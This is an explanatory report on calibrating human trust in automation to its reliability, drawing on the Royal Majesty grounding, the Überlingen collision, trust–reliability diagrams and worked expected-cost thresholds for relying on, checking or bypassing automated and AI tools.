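# Matching human trust in autonomous systems to their reliability

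## What trust, reliance and reliability mean

Trust in automation is a subject within human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Automation means any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process, so it covers a ship's autopilot, a factory controller, a satnav and an AI assistant that writes code. Researchers study when people let such systems act for them, when they refuse, and whether they are right in each case. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the source of one of the two definitions of trust that AI researchers cite most, begins with two opposite failures.

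On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket. Its officers believed they were about 17 miles away from there. A loose wire in the antenna of the ship's GPS receiver seems to have started the trouble, according to the Royal Gazette's *A loose wire led to Majesty grounding*. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), describes what followed. Without satellite data, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading and becomes less accurate as wind and current push the ship aside. The receiver chirped for one second, then showed the letters SOL and DR on a display about three inches high. The watch officers knew what the letters meant, but all of them testified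 that they had not seen them. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions.

The crew had several chances to catch the error that evening. The chief officer identified a radar target as the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, though glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it. The second officer told the master he had seen the next buoy when he had not, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB listed the officers' "overreliance" on the automated bridge system first among the causes.

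Lee and See's opposite case comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the equipment could have given them. The evidence is Shoshana Zuboff's 1980s fieldwork on the computerisation of work. One operator she quotes had always judged a boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of the fire, and felt uneasy at being moved away from them. His unease is understandable, but it was not evidence of how well a controller would run the plant.

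### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, either a machine or another human, will help achieve that person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, meaning that they stand to lose something. Under this definition, people don't need to trust a device if its result is certain or if nothing they want depends on it.

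Other researchers had defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to act, or as the act itself. Lee and See separate these using a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Suppose a driver believes, from experience and from what other people have told her, that her satnav usually finds the quicker road. Her beliefs about the device combine into a confident feeling about it. This feeling is an attitude, and it is what Lee and See call trust. Her decision to follow the device this morning is an intention, and turning where it directs her is reliance.

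The distinction between trust, intention and behaviour matters because other factors affect each step. Lee and See list workload, the effort of engaging the system, perceived risk and operators' confidence in their own skill as factors that affect whether trust leads to an intention to rely on the system. That confidence can be quite unreasonable. In one experiment they review, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system modelled on their own behaviour, which performed exactly as well as they did. Time limits and mistakes in setting up the system can then affect whether people act on their intention.

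Reliance on a system does not always reflect trust in it, so an observer cannot infer an operator's trust just from whether the system is on. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on in an emergency. Another may distrust the system but leave it running because she is busy with three other jobs and cannot do a fourth by hand.

Recent evidence for the second pattern comes from *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025). In this study, 17 US Army aviators ran four tasks at once in a simulator, with automation available for each. They completed one questionnaire on their general readiness to trust automation and another, after every trial, on their trust in this system. Neither set of answers predicted how long they left the automation on. The type of task mattered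 much more. The aviators voluntarily handed over resource management in 59 of 68 cases, but communications in only 25 of 68. Workload mattered too. When the simulator prompted them to engage the automation, their average workload rating was about 21 where they complied and about 16 where they did not.

With 17 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest link between trust and reliance. The aviators also had little to lose in a five-minute simulator trial, so the vulnerability in Lee and See's definition of trust was largely missing. The experiment does show that it is risky to infer trust from reliance, or reliance from trust, but it doesn't overturn the older finding, which Lee and See draw from many studies, that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't.

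Some studies of programming tools treat the rate at which programmers accept an assistant's suggestions as a measure of their trust in it, according to Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*. But time pressure and the type of task also affect that rate, and many developers who say they distrust the accuracy of these assistants still use them.

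### The rival definition: willingness to be vulnerable

The other much-cited definition comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. They had colleagues, bosses and subordinates in mind. In their model, trust depends on the truster's general propensity to trust and on the ability, benevolence (wanting to do the truster good) and integrity (keeping to principles the truster accepts) that the truster perceives in the other party.

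Willingness to trust carries no risk until a person acts on it, for instance when a supervisor lets an employee handle an important account. Mayer and colleagues propose that people take such a step when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. They also distinguish trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any double-dealing. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but her predictability doesn't make employees more willing to bring her bad news.

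This definition places trust one step later in the Ajzen and Fishbein chain, at intention. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, explain how it fits with Lee and See's definition. They treat Lee and See's trust as "perceived trustworthiness", which the person weighs against perceived risk, and they call the resulting decision trust. (Mayer and colleagues place this weighing a step later, between trust and the act.) A driver might say that she trusts her satnav to find the best route in rush hour and then stay on her usual road. Lee and See would say that she trusts the device but does not rely on it, while Wisniewski and colleagues would say that she has decided not to trust it on this occasion.

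The second definition changes what researchers have to measure. Wisniewski and colleagues point out that asking people how much they trust a system measures only perceived trustworthiness, because it captures their attitude. To measure willingness, researchers need to ask about it separately or observe what people do while controlling for factors such as workload.

The choice of definition also changes who counts as having made a mistake about trust. Suppose a driver knows exactly how poor his outdated satnav is, but follows it into a traffic jam because he wrongly believes his own sense of direction is even worse. By Lee and See's definition, his trust was accurate and his mistake was about his own ability. Wisniewski and colleagues would call his trust inappropriate, because he decided to trust the satnav when he should not have. They count this in favour of their model, since comparing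 trust with capability alone would miss the bad decision. That is a fair point about decisions, but attitude is a better guide to whether people understand a machine, because a change in the stakes or in the driver's self-confidence can alter his decision without altering his opinion of the satnav.

The management definition is also hard to apply to machines. Mayer and colleagues limit it to parties that the truster perceives as acting with volition, and few people would say that a valve controller does. Philosophers still dispute whether one can trust a machine at all or only rely on it.

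### Reliability, proficiency and trustworthiness

Trust and reliance belong to the person. The remaining terms describe the system. Reliability is the probability that the system does a stated task correctly under stated conditions:

R(task, conditions) = P(correct result | task, conditions)

A reliability figure is incomplete unless it specifies the task, the conditions and what counts as correct. For example, the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver was accurate to within 100 metres when fully operational, but in dead-reckoning mode it was at least 15 miles out by the second evening. If "correct" means within one mile of the true position, the receiver's reliability was close to 1 when fully operational and close to 0 in dead-reckoning mode by that evening.

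The ship also carried Loran-C, an older system that fixes a position from radio stations on land. Its accuracy varied with location even when it was working properly. Near Bermuda the lines of position cross at shallow angles, and the navigator told the NTSB that he would expect the two instruments to differ there by half a mile to a mile. Closer to the United States, where the lines cross more sharply, he would have expected them to agree to within about 500 metres. Lee and See note that weather and poor maintenance can also change a system's reliability.

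Proficiency is what a system can do across tasks and conditions, so it consists of many reliabilities, one for each task under each set of conditions. Mayer and colleagues argue that trust in people also depends on the task, so the question "Do you trust them?" should be followed by "trust them to do what?" A skilled technical analyst, for example, may be the wrong person to call an important customer.

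Trustworthiness is wider again: it takes in all the properties of a system that justify trusting it. The word is easily confused with trust, but as Baltes and colleagues stress, trust is the attitude of the person and trustworthiness a property of whatever the person trusts. Lee and See often use trustworthiness and capability interchangeably. They do, however, sort the information that can support trust under three headings:

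- Performance is what the system does and has done, including its reliability.
- Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are now using it within that intention.

The headings are useful because a system can do well on one and badly on another. When the Royal Majesty left Bermuda, the navigator compared the GPS with the Loran-C and found they agreed to within about a mile, so on performance he had no cause for alarm. But the manufacturer had designed the GPS receiver in the 1980s as a stand-alone device, at a time when navigators commonly used dead reckoning. On this ship the receiver fed an autopilot, whose maker said nobody had told it that the receiver would default to dead reckoning when it lost the satellites. Anyone who had asked about the receiver's purpose and process would have found a reason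 for caution despite its good record.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997, Parasuraman, a psychologist, and Riley, a researcher at the engineering company Honeywell, introduced the standard terms for what people do with automation, rightly or wrongly. Use is the neutral term for voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which shows in poor monitoring and biased decisions. The crew on watch aboard the Royal Majesty are a clear example of misuse.

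Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, as in the paper mills. Parasuraman and Riley trace it most often to false alarms, which multiply when designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of faults and goes off wrongly in 1% of checks where there is no fault, and one check in a thousand has a fault. In 100,000 checks, it would detect 99 of the 100 faults and raise about 999 false alarms, so about ten of every eleven alarms would be false. An operator would have good reason to start ignoring this alarm, but it would still be disuse if he missed a real fault as a result.

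Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it, so that the operator is left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Abuse can lead to misuse and disuse, which makes it hard to blame an accident on one party. The NTSB blamed the Royal Majesty's officers, but the same finding also blamed the cruise line for failing to train them adequately in the automated system, and cited deficiencies in the system's design and operating procedures. The receiver had a switch for an external alarm that would have sounded or flashed when the satellite data failed, but nobody had connected an alarm to it.

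Misuse and disuse are behaviours, so neither proves that an operator trusts a system too much or too little. Overtrust, which is trust beyond what the system can do, often leads to misuse, and undertrust, which is less trust than the system's abilities warrant, often leads to disuse. But an overloaded operator may leave a bad system running even though she knows exactly how bad it is. Teaching her about its faults would not change what she does, but giving her another person to share the work might.

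## The four regions of trust and reliability

When the problem is an operator's trust rather than her workload, the solution may be to raise or lower that trust. Lee and See call the match between trust and capability calibration, and credit the idea to a 1987 paper by Bonnie Muir and later work by Lee and Neville Moray. Muir was a doctoral student in Moray's group at Toronto, where the experimental study of trust in machines more or less began. Her advice to designers does not assume that more trust is better. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) summarises it as saying that designers should make a machine's trustworthiness easier to perceive, let users adjust the criteria they judge it by, help them decide which functions to hand over, and correct any parts of their trust that are still miscalibrated.

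### Where the picture comes from

The plot of trust against reliability came sixteen years later, from work on software for air traffic controllers. In *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003) reviewed the research on trust for EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation. (ATM stands for air traffic management.) They drew a square with system reliability along the bottom and trust up the side, each running from low to high. They explain that a controller can correctly trust a reliable system, correctly distrust an unreliable one, trust a system too much, or trust it too little. They titled the drawing a "theoretical relationship", which is accurate because they offer no data for it and put no units on the axes.

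Kelly (2003) reused the drawing in a shorter companion volume, also titled *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, to argue that training should not aim for blind trust. If a system is unreliable, trainers should teach controllers not to trust it.

The drawing reached a wider audience through the US Air Force. Zacharias, in *Autonomous Horizons*, a slide briefing he gave in 2016 as the Air Force's chief scientist, showed a "partitioned trust/reliability space" and credited it to "Kelley et al, 2003". The misspelling makes the source hard to find. But Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Horizons*, the book that followed the briefing, spell the name correctly and list the EUROCONTROL review. In their version the four regions are:

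| | Low reliability | High reliability |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Overtrust | Justified trust |
| **Low trust** | Justified distrust | Undertrust |

(They write "appropriate" where the table has "justified".) A point in this square stands for one person's trust in one system doing one task, so the same person can be in several regions at once. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of research on trust in AI, describes people as having such a mixture of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust.

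### What each region costs

Zacharias and colleagues use accidents to illustrate how overtrust can lead to catastrophic errors. A DC-10 airliner landed at Kennedy Airport about 50 knots too fast and touched down about halfway along the runway. A faulty automatic throttle was probably responsible, and the crew, apparently not watching the airspeed, never noticed. In 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot failed to identify a lorry across its path, and the Tesla driver died. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver for not giving way, but it also blamed the Tesla driver's "overreliance" on the automation and a design that let him disengage from driving for long periods. Zacharias and colleagues call this overtrust, which is plausible, though the NTSB's word describes the driver's behaviour rather than his opinion of the car.

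Another of their examples fits the square less well. A DC-10 crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica after its crew loaded incorrect navigation data, prepared on a computer on the ground. The aircraft's navigation system correctly followed the programmed route, which led into the mountain. The crew overtrusted "the system" only if the system includes the ground computer and the people who entered the data, so anyone using the square has to decide what the system is before placing a point.

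Undertrust leads to underuse, and sometimes to extra work. In the 1990s, the European research programme PHARE tested planning tools meant to let each air traffic controller handle more aircraft. One tool could lead the planning controller to have an aircraft climb safely in front of another. The tactical controllers, who had to carry out such plans, did not trust them. They watched these cases carefully, expecting the aircraft to come too close, which may have added to their mental workload. Kelly and colleagues report that controllers' mistrust of the tools was one reason given for the trial's failure to show the expected gains in capacity.

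Justified distrust also causes problems, even though the person has made no mistake. In a later PHARE trial, the system did not always give controllers information about conflicts between aircraft, and the information it did give was sometimes ambiguous or contradictory. Controllers tended to go back to the methods they would have used without it. The automation then hindered them, because they had to work around equipment designed for a different way of working. The right response was to fix the tools rather than give controllers more training in how to trust them.

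Even when trust is justified, people will miss some of a reliable system's rare faults because they check it less often. Kelly and colleagues make this point with Moray's re-analysis of a well-known experiment on complacency, the failure to monitor a reliable system closely enough. The original researchers took missed faults as a sign of complacency. Moray argued that the operators were probably checking about as often as they should have, given everything else they had to watch, and that operators cannot catch every fault even with the best possible schedule of checks.

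A missed fault does not prove overtrust. Suppose an operator checks a display once a minute, and a fault does its damage within 20 seconds. If faults can start at any moment, two in three will do their damage between checks. The operator could check every 20 seconds instead, but then he would have to neglect something else. To prove overtrust, an investigator would have to show that the operator checked less often than a sensible person would have in his place. Moray concluded that designers of very reliable systems should put effort into alarms, which must be more reliable than the equipment they monitor and rarely sound without cause.

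The regions can also mislead about imperfect tools. Short-Term Conflict Alert, which warns controllers that two aircraft may soon come too close, had known reliability problems, yet Kelly and colleagues found that controllers had come to accept and rely on it. They conclude that controllers will trust automation so long as they understand its limitations and can clearly see its benefits. If these controllers knew when to discount the tool's warnings and still kept their own watch on the traffic, they did not overtrust it, though a strict reader of the square might place them under overtrust because their trust was high and the tool's reliability was less than high. How reliable a tool needs to be depends on its use, so the choice of where to divide the reliability axis needs its own justification.

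### The diagonal

A year after the EUROCONTROL review, Lee and See also put trust on the vertical axis, but they put the automation's capability on the horizontal axis. They drew a diagonal line on which trust matches capability, rather than dividing the space into four regions. Above the line is overtrust, and below it is what they call distrust (undertrust in this report). Baltes and colleagues redrew the diagram in 2025 for their review of trust in programming assistants.

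A person with little trust in a poor system is low on the diagonal of this drawing, and a person with great trust in an excellent system is high on it. Both are well calibrated, so the drawing has no separate region for justified distrust.

To compare the two drawings, put trust and reliability on the same scale from 0 to 1. Trust of 0.95 then means that the person expects the system to be right 95 times in 100. This is a simplification, since trust is an attitude and not only an estimate, but it lets the size of the error be written as

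gap = trust − reliability

A positive gap is overtrust on the diagonal drawing and a negative gap is undertrust. For the four regions, cut both axes at 0.5. The two drawings then treat the same people quite differently:

| Trust | Reliability | Region | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | Justified trust | +0.35 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | Overtrust | +0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | Justified distrust | −0.35 |
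| 0.45 | 0.55 | Undertrust | −0.10 |

The people with the large gaps are in the "justified" regions, and the people with the small gaps are in the regions of error.

With both cuts at 0.5, everyone in the overtrust region has trust of at least 0.5 in a system whose reliability is below 0.5, so their gap is always positive. Likewise, the gap is always negative in the undertrust region. The drawings can therefore differ on whether there is an error, but not on its direction. In the justified trust region, the gap can be as large as 0.5 (complete trust in a system that is right half the time), while in the overtrust region it can be only 0.01 (trust of 0.50 and reliability of 0.49). If the cuts are at different points on the two axes, the drawings can also differ on direction. For example, if trust counts as high from 0.3 and reliability only from 0.7, trust of 0.4 in a system with reliability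 of 0.6 falls under overtrust, although the person expects less of the system than it delivers.

Moving the thresholds also changes which region a case falls in. If the task is dangerous and both thresholds are set at 0.9, trust of 0.95 with reliability of 0.60 becomes overtrust, and trust of 0.55 with reliability of 0.45 becomes justified distrust. The gaps between trust and reliability stay at 0.35 and 0.10.

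Each drawing is still right about something. The four regions correctly sort the two decisions in the following example. Suppose a person must either rely on the system or do the task alone, and alone she would succeed half the time. She relies on the system whenever she expects it to do better than that. With trust of 0.95 and reliability of 0.60, she rightly relies on it and gets 60 successes in 100 instead of 50. With trust of 0.55 and reliability of 0.45, she also relies on it, but this is a mistake because she gets only 45.

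But the wrong decision leads to only five extra failures in 100 tasks. In the "justified" case she expects five failures in 100 and gets 40. If she has planned for five, she will probably check too little of the system's work and prepare no fallback, which could easily do more harm than the wrong decision. This problem is visible when her trust is compared with the diagonal, but not from the region alone.

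The four regions suit a choice between two options with a defensible threshold, such as whether to switch on an autopilot or approve a tool for use. They also include justified distrust, which is useful to trainers who might otherwise assume that their job is to build confidence. The diagonal suits questions of degree, such as how closely to monitor a system or how much of its output to check. These questions are common. Lee and See admit that describing automation as engaged or disengaged is a simplification, since people often rely on it to varying degrees. Kelly and colleagues divide their square into regions, but they also describe experiments by Muir and Moray, and others on naval command systems, that found levels of trust anywhere between none and total.

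The diagonal better shows how well a person knows a machine, but it is difficult to use in practice. An operator who rates her trust as 7 on a ten-point scale does not necessarily expect the machine to succeed 70% of the time, so a researcher cannot simply subtract a reliability figure from her rating.

Both drawings also assume that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one line, which some researchers reject. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* describes a rival view in which the two are separate, so a person can have much of both, as in "trust but verify" or "healthy distrust". This view is appealing as a way to discourage overtrust, but the survey notes that work on it mostly repeats common-sense assumptions instead of providing evidence. In contrast, Kelly and colleagues report a questionnaire study by Jian and colleagues which found that researchers could treat trust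 and distrust as two ends of a single scale. Until someone produces better evidence for two dimensions, a single vertical axis seems reasonable.

### Paths through the space

A point in either drawing describes one moment. Zacharias suggested using the square to explore how trust and reliability change over time, but his briefing does not do so. In the basic case, a system becomes less reliable and then recovers, and trust lags behind both changes.

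Suppose a user begins with trust of 0.90 in a system with reliability of 0.95. A component fails and reliability drops to 0.30, but the user has not yet noticed. The point moves left, from justified trust into overtrust, and the gap goes from −0.05 to +0.60. After several visible failures, the user's trust falls to 0.25, so the point drops into justified distrust. Engineers then repair the system and reliability returns to 0.95. The point moves right, into undertrust, with a gap of −0.70. It returns to the top right only when the user's trust recovers, having gone anticlockwise around the square.

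Only the first step occurred on the Royal Majesty. The position display became unreliable, but judging from the officers' behaviour, their trust in it did not change before the ship ran aground.

Slow deterioration is harder to see, especially on the square. If reliability falls from 0.95 to 0.55 while trust stays at 0.90, the point remains in the region of justified trust even though the gap grows to +0.35. A later drop from 0.50 to 0.49 moves the point into the overtrust region, although the gap barely changes. The gap therefore gives earlier warning of overtrust than the region does. Users may also miss a slow decline. Kelly and colleagues describe a study in which medical staff began to doubt a decision-support system only when its errors were large.

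People may take longer to recover from undertrust than to fall into it. Kelly states that experiments show "conclusively" that distrust resists change more than trust does. A controller interviewed for another European project went further, saying that an imagined tool "would never be trustworthy again if it failed". Some of this is to be expected, because a person who keeps using a bad system will run into its failures, provided they are visible, while a person who has stopped using a system has few chances to see that it now works.

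Still, "conclusively" is too strong, because the companion review by Kelly and colleagues includes experiments by Lewandowsky and others in which faults sharply reduced trust and a later period without faults restored it. Those participants had to keep operating a simulated plant, but a controller who switches a tool off can leave it off. Lewandowsky and colleagues also saw some value in the sharp fall, because a person facing a fault on a flight deck may have to take over at once.

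In some emergencies there is no time for trust to change. Toshiyuki Inagaki, whose work Kelly and colleagues cite, argued that in such cases the automation must have the final authority to decide or act. A 2002 collision between two aircraft shows what can happen when pilots have seconds to choose and it is unclear who has that authority.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev Tu-154M passenger jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft and advises the pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one advises its crew to climb and the other advises its crew to descend.

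According to Zacharias, TCAS advised the Boeing crew to descend and the Tupolev crew to climb. The air traffic controller, who did not know about these advisories, told the Tupolev crew to descend. The Boeing crew obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The collision might not have happened if both crews had followed TCAS.

TCAS gave advice that would probably have kept the aircraft apart, so its reliability was high. The Boeing crew followed the advice, which suggests they belong in the square's region of justified trust, while the Tupolev crew did not, which suggests undertrust.

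The Boeing crew seem to have trusted TCAS appropriately rather than overtrusted it, even though they died. TCAS is reliable under stated conditions, which include how the other crew responds. Its advice to descend is good unless the other aircraft descends too. The Boeing crew had good reason to expect the Tupolev to climb or at least stay level, so their trust was sound given what they could know.

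The case that the Tupolev crew undertrusted TCAS is much weaker, because they may have been following their manual rather than acting on a low opinion of the equipment. The manual treated keeping a lookout and carrying out the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. The controller also told the crew to descend a few seconds before TCAS advised them to climb, and he then repeated the instruction. German accident investigators listed the crew's descent against the TCAS advice among the immediate causes, but they also found that the international rules on such systems, and the national rules and company instructions based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory.

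The crew were also choosing between two advisers, which neither drawing can represent. Nobody knows how likely they thought each adviser was to be right, but suppose they put the chance at 0.95 for TCAS and 0.98 for the controller. They would obey the controller even though their trust in TCAS was very high. If they made a mistake about trust, it may have been about the controller, who was missing the one piece of information that mattered. Describing the decision properly would require a point for each adviser and a comparison between them. Treating the crew as a single decision-maker is also a simplification, since one of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out TCAS's advice to climb while the aircraft was descending.

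Zacharias listed the accident under "differing intentions" among team members, separately from his examples of overtrust, and did not class it as undertrust either. "Differing intentions" seems the better description. The Tupolev crew rejected advice that turned out to be correct, so their behaviour was disuse if one judges by the outcome. But it is hard to call it disuse given the procedures they had, and there is no good evidence that they undertrusted TCAS.

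If undertrust had been the problem, airlines could have helped prevent another collision by teaching pilots how accurate TCAS is. But that training would not have told a crew what to do when an accurate machine and a competent controller gave opposite instructions. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures to direct pilots to follow TCAS even if the controller tells them to do something else.

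## How reliable is reliable enough to rely on

The Tupolev crew had to choose between two advisers. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a machine makes a similar choice, usually between using the machine and doing the task themselves. A satnav that finds the quickest route 70% of the time is worth following in an unfamiliar city, but probably not on a commute the driver has made for ten years. The reliability needed to justify relying on a machine therefore varies with how well the person would do without it, how much time and effort that would take, and how much harm an error would do.

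### The cut between relying and working by hand

Suppose a person can either accept a machine's output or do the task by hand. Call the machine's reliability p and her own reliability h. Working by hand costs her c in time and effort, and an error costs L in the same units, whoever makes it. If she accepts the output, her expected cost is (1 − p)L. If she works by hand, it is c + (1 − h)L. Accepting is cheaper when

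(1 − p)L < c + (1 − h)L

which simplifies to

p > h − c/L

Suppose she is right 90% of the time and working by hand costs 10. If an error costs 1,000, she should rely on the machine when its reliability is above 0.89. If an error costs 100, the threshold is 0.80. If an error costs 20, the threshold is 0.40, so she may do best to rely on a machine that is wrong more often than it is right. For the same person, a machine with a reliability of 0.85 is good enough when an error costs 100 but not when it costs 1,000.

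*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) derives the same rule in different notation. In one example, the person never makes a mistake, but the effort of doing the task cancels out a quarter of the value of making a right decision instead of a wrong one. Relying on the machine is then worthwhile if it is right at least 75% of the time. The rule assumes that the person is equally accurate on every case, knows the machine's chance of being right and always picks the option with the higher expected payoff. Real people fall short on all three counts, so the rule describes how they should decide but doesn't predict what they will do.

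As the stakes L grow, c/L shrinks towards zero and the cut rises towards h, the person's own reliability, but never above it. If the best available doctor correctly diagnoses a rare disease 60% of the time, a machine that is right 65% of the time is the better choice, however much is at stake.

People usually expect a dangerous task to require a very reliable machine, which makes sense when the alternative is to do nothing. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) studies software that infers what its teammates want and acts on the inference. If a correct action gains one unit and a wrong action loses ℓ units, acting beats doing nothing only when accuracy exceeds ℓ/(1 + ℓ). That threshold is 50% when a wrong action loses as much as a correct one gains, 90% when it loses nine times as much, and 99% when it loses 99 times as much. An airline can hold an automatic landing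 system to this stricter standard before take-off, because it can cancel the flight. A crew already in the air has to land somehow, so they should compare the system with their own flying.

Some researchers cite a fixed figure. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) puts a threshold for diagnostic aids at a reliability of about 0.75, below which people may keep depending on an aid even though they would do better to ignore it. That may be a fair average for the tasks in those experiments, but the same threshold can't be right for both a task that people do correctly 60% of the time unaided and one they do correctly 99% of the time.

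The rule also treats all errors as equally costly. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, drop this simplification for fault detection. Their method compares human and machine on missed faults and false alarms separately, and accounts for how common faults are. Suppose 100 faults occur in 10,000 checks. The machine misses 1% of the faults and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other checks, while the human misses 10% and raises a false alarm in 1%. Each missed fault costs 1,000.

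| | Missed faults | False alarms | Total cost if a false alarm costs 1 | Total cost if a false alarm costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine** | 1 | 990 | 1,990 | 100,000 |
| **Human** | 10 | 99 | 10,099 | 19,900 |

The human is right in about 99% of checks and the machine in about 90%, but the machine is a much better choice when false alarms do little harm.

An average also doesn't show how widely outcomes vary. Wisniewski and colleagues compare the range of outcomes with and without the machine. In their example, an outdated satnav suggests a detour that will probably get the driver to work early but could make her late, while her usual road will almost certainly get her there slightly early. Before an important meeting, she might sensibly take the usual road even if the detour is faster on average.

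### Misjudging oneself

The driver who knew his satnav was poor but followed it into a traffic jam had underrated his own sense of direction. People can also overrate themselves. Suppose a person is right 90% of the time but believes she is right 97% of the time. With c = 10 and L = 1,000, she sets the cutoff at 0.96 instead of 0.89 and rejects a machine with a reliability of 0.92, which is disuse even though she doesn't undertrust the machine.

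*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, argues that people generally overestimate their own performance. It describes experiments in which students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. A computer aid gave its answer after each student did. At the end, the students chose whether their own answers or the aid's would decide how many cafeteria coupons they earned. Even among students who had learned that the aid did far better than they did, 81% chose their own answers.

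Overconfidence is only part of the explanation. In one of the experiments, nearly a quarter of the students said they trusted the aid less than themselves, but others felt they ought to earn the coupons by their own work. That preference is reasonable when only a food coupon is at stake, but it would be a poor reason for a radiologist to ignore an aid's better diagnosis.

### Checking the output

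People often have a third option, which is to look over the machine's output before accepting it. Suppose a check costs k and catches a fraction d of the machine's errors. The expected cost of checking is then

k + (1 − d)(1 − p)L

Suppose a machine has a reliability of 0.92, an error costs 1,000, and a check costs 10 and catches 80% of errors. As before, working by hand costs 10 and the person is right 90% of the time.

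| Option | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rely without checking | 0.08 × 1,000 | 80 |
| Work by hand | 10 + 0.10 × 1,000 | 110 |
| Check the output | 10 + 0.20 × 0.08 × 1,000 | 26 |

Checking has the lowest total cost by a wide margin, even though a check costs as much as doing the whole task by hand, because an error does harm only if the machine makes it and the check then misses it. The total of 26 leaves out the cost of fixing the errors she finds. If she redoes those tasks by hand, at an expected cost of 110 each, the total rises to about 33, which is still the lowest.

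With these figures, working by hand is best when the machine's reliability is below 0.50, checking is best between 0.50 and about 0.99, and relying without checking is best above that. At the earlier threshold of 0.89, relying and working by hand cost the same, and checking costs less than a third as much as either. If an error costs only 20, however, checking is never the cheapest option, and the threshold of 0.40 between working by hand and relying applies again.

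Sorting machines into "trust" and "do not trust" leaves no place for checking. The person who checks every output knows that the machine is right 92% of the time and has chosen the most efficient way to use it. An observer who sees her checking might wrongly decide that she distrusts the machine, while a manager who hears her praise it might wrongly tell her to stop checking. The reliability axis needs three bands, with borders that depend on the task. She still needs accurate trust to know which band applies.

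Checking is worthwhile in this example only if it catches more than one in eight errors. People may catch a smaller share of the errors that matter most. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. An organisation that relies on human review should therefore measure d, for instance by planting known errors, rather than assume that reviewers will notice what is wrong.

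### When either can save the outcome, and when both must be right

Zacharias included two formulas for combining a person with a machine in his 2016 Air Force briefing. His example is a human who is right 90% of the time and a machine that is right 85% of the time. If either can save the outcome, which he calls a parallel system, the pair fails only when both fail:

1 − (1 − 0.90)(1 − 0.85) = 0.985

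His slide rounds this to 98%. If both must be right, which he calls a serial system, the pair succeeds much less often:

0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, or about 77%

Both formulas can apply to the same equipment. Suppose a guard and a smoke detector both watch a building, either can call the fire brigade, and the 90% and 85% figures hold both for noticing a fire and for staying quiet when there is none. Together they would catch 98.5% of fires, but both would stay quiet only 76.5% of the time when there was no fire. If the brigade came only when both called, it would respond to 76.5% of fires and stay away 98.5% of the time when there was none.

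The formulas are correct only if the errors are independent, meaning the human is no more likely to fail on the cases where the machine fails than on any others. If the human always defers to the machine, she is right exactly when it is right, and the 98.5% falls to 85%, which is worse than the 90% she would have achieved alone.

Errors can also coincide when nobody defers, because the same case may be hard for both. Beaumaster and Schrater show how much this matters with two judges who are each right 80% of the time. If only one judge needs to be right, the system fails in 4% of cases when their errors are independent and in 20% when they make exactly the same errors. If both must be right, shared errors lower the failure rate from 36% to 20%.

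A second AI model is not necessarily an independent check. In one test, Beaumaster and Schrater had copies of the same language model infer what a teammate was doing. The error rate was 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. If the copies' errors had been independent, switching to the stronger model would have cut the chance that three copies were all wrong from 3.4% to 0.15%. The chance actually fell from 16% to 9%.

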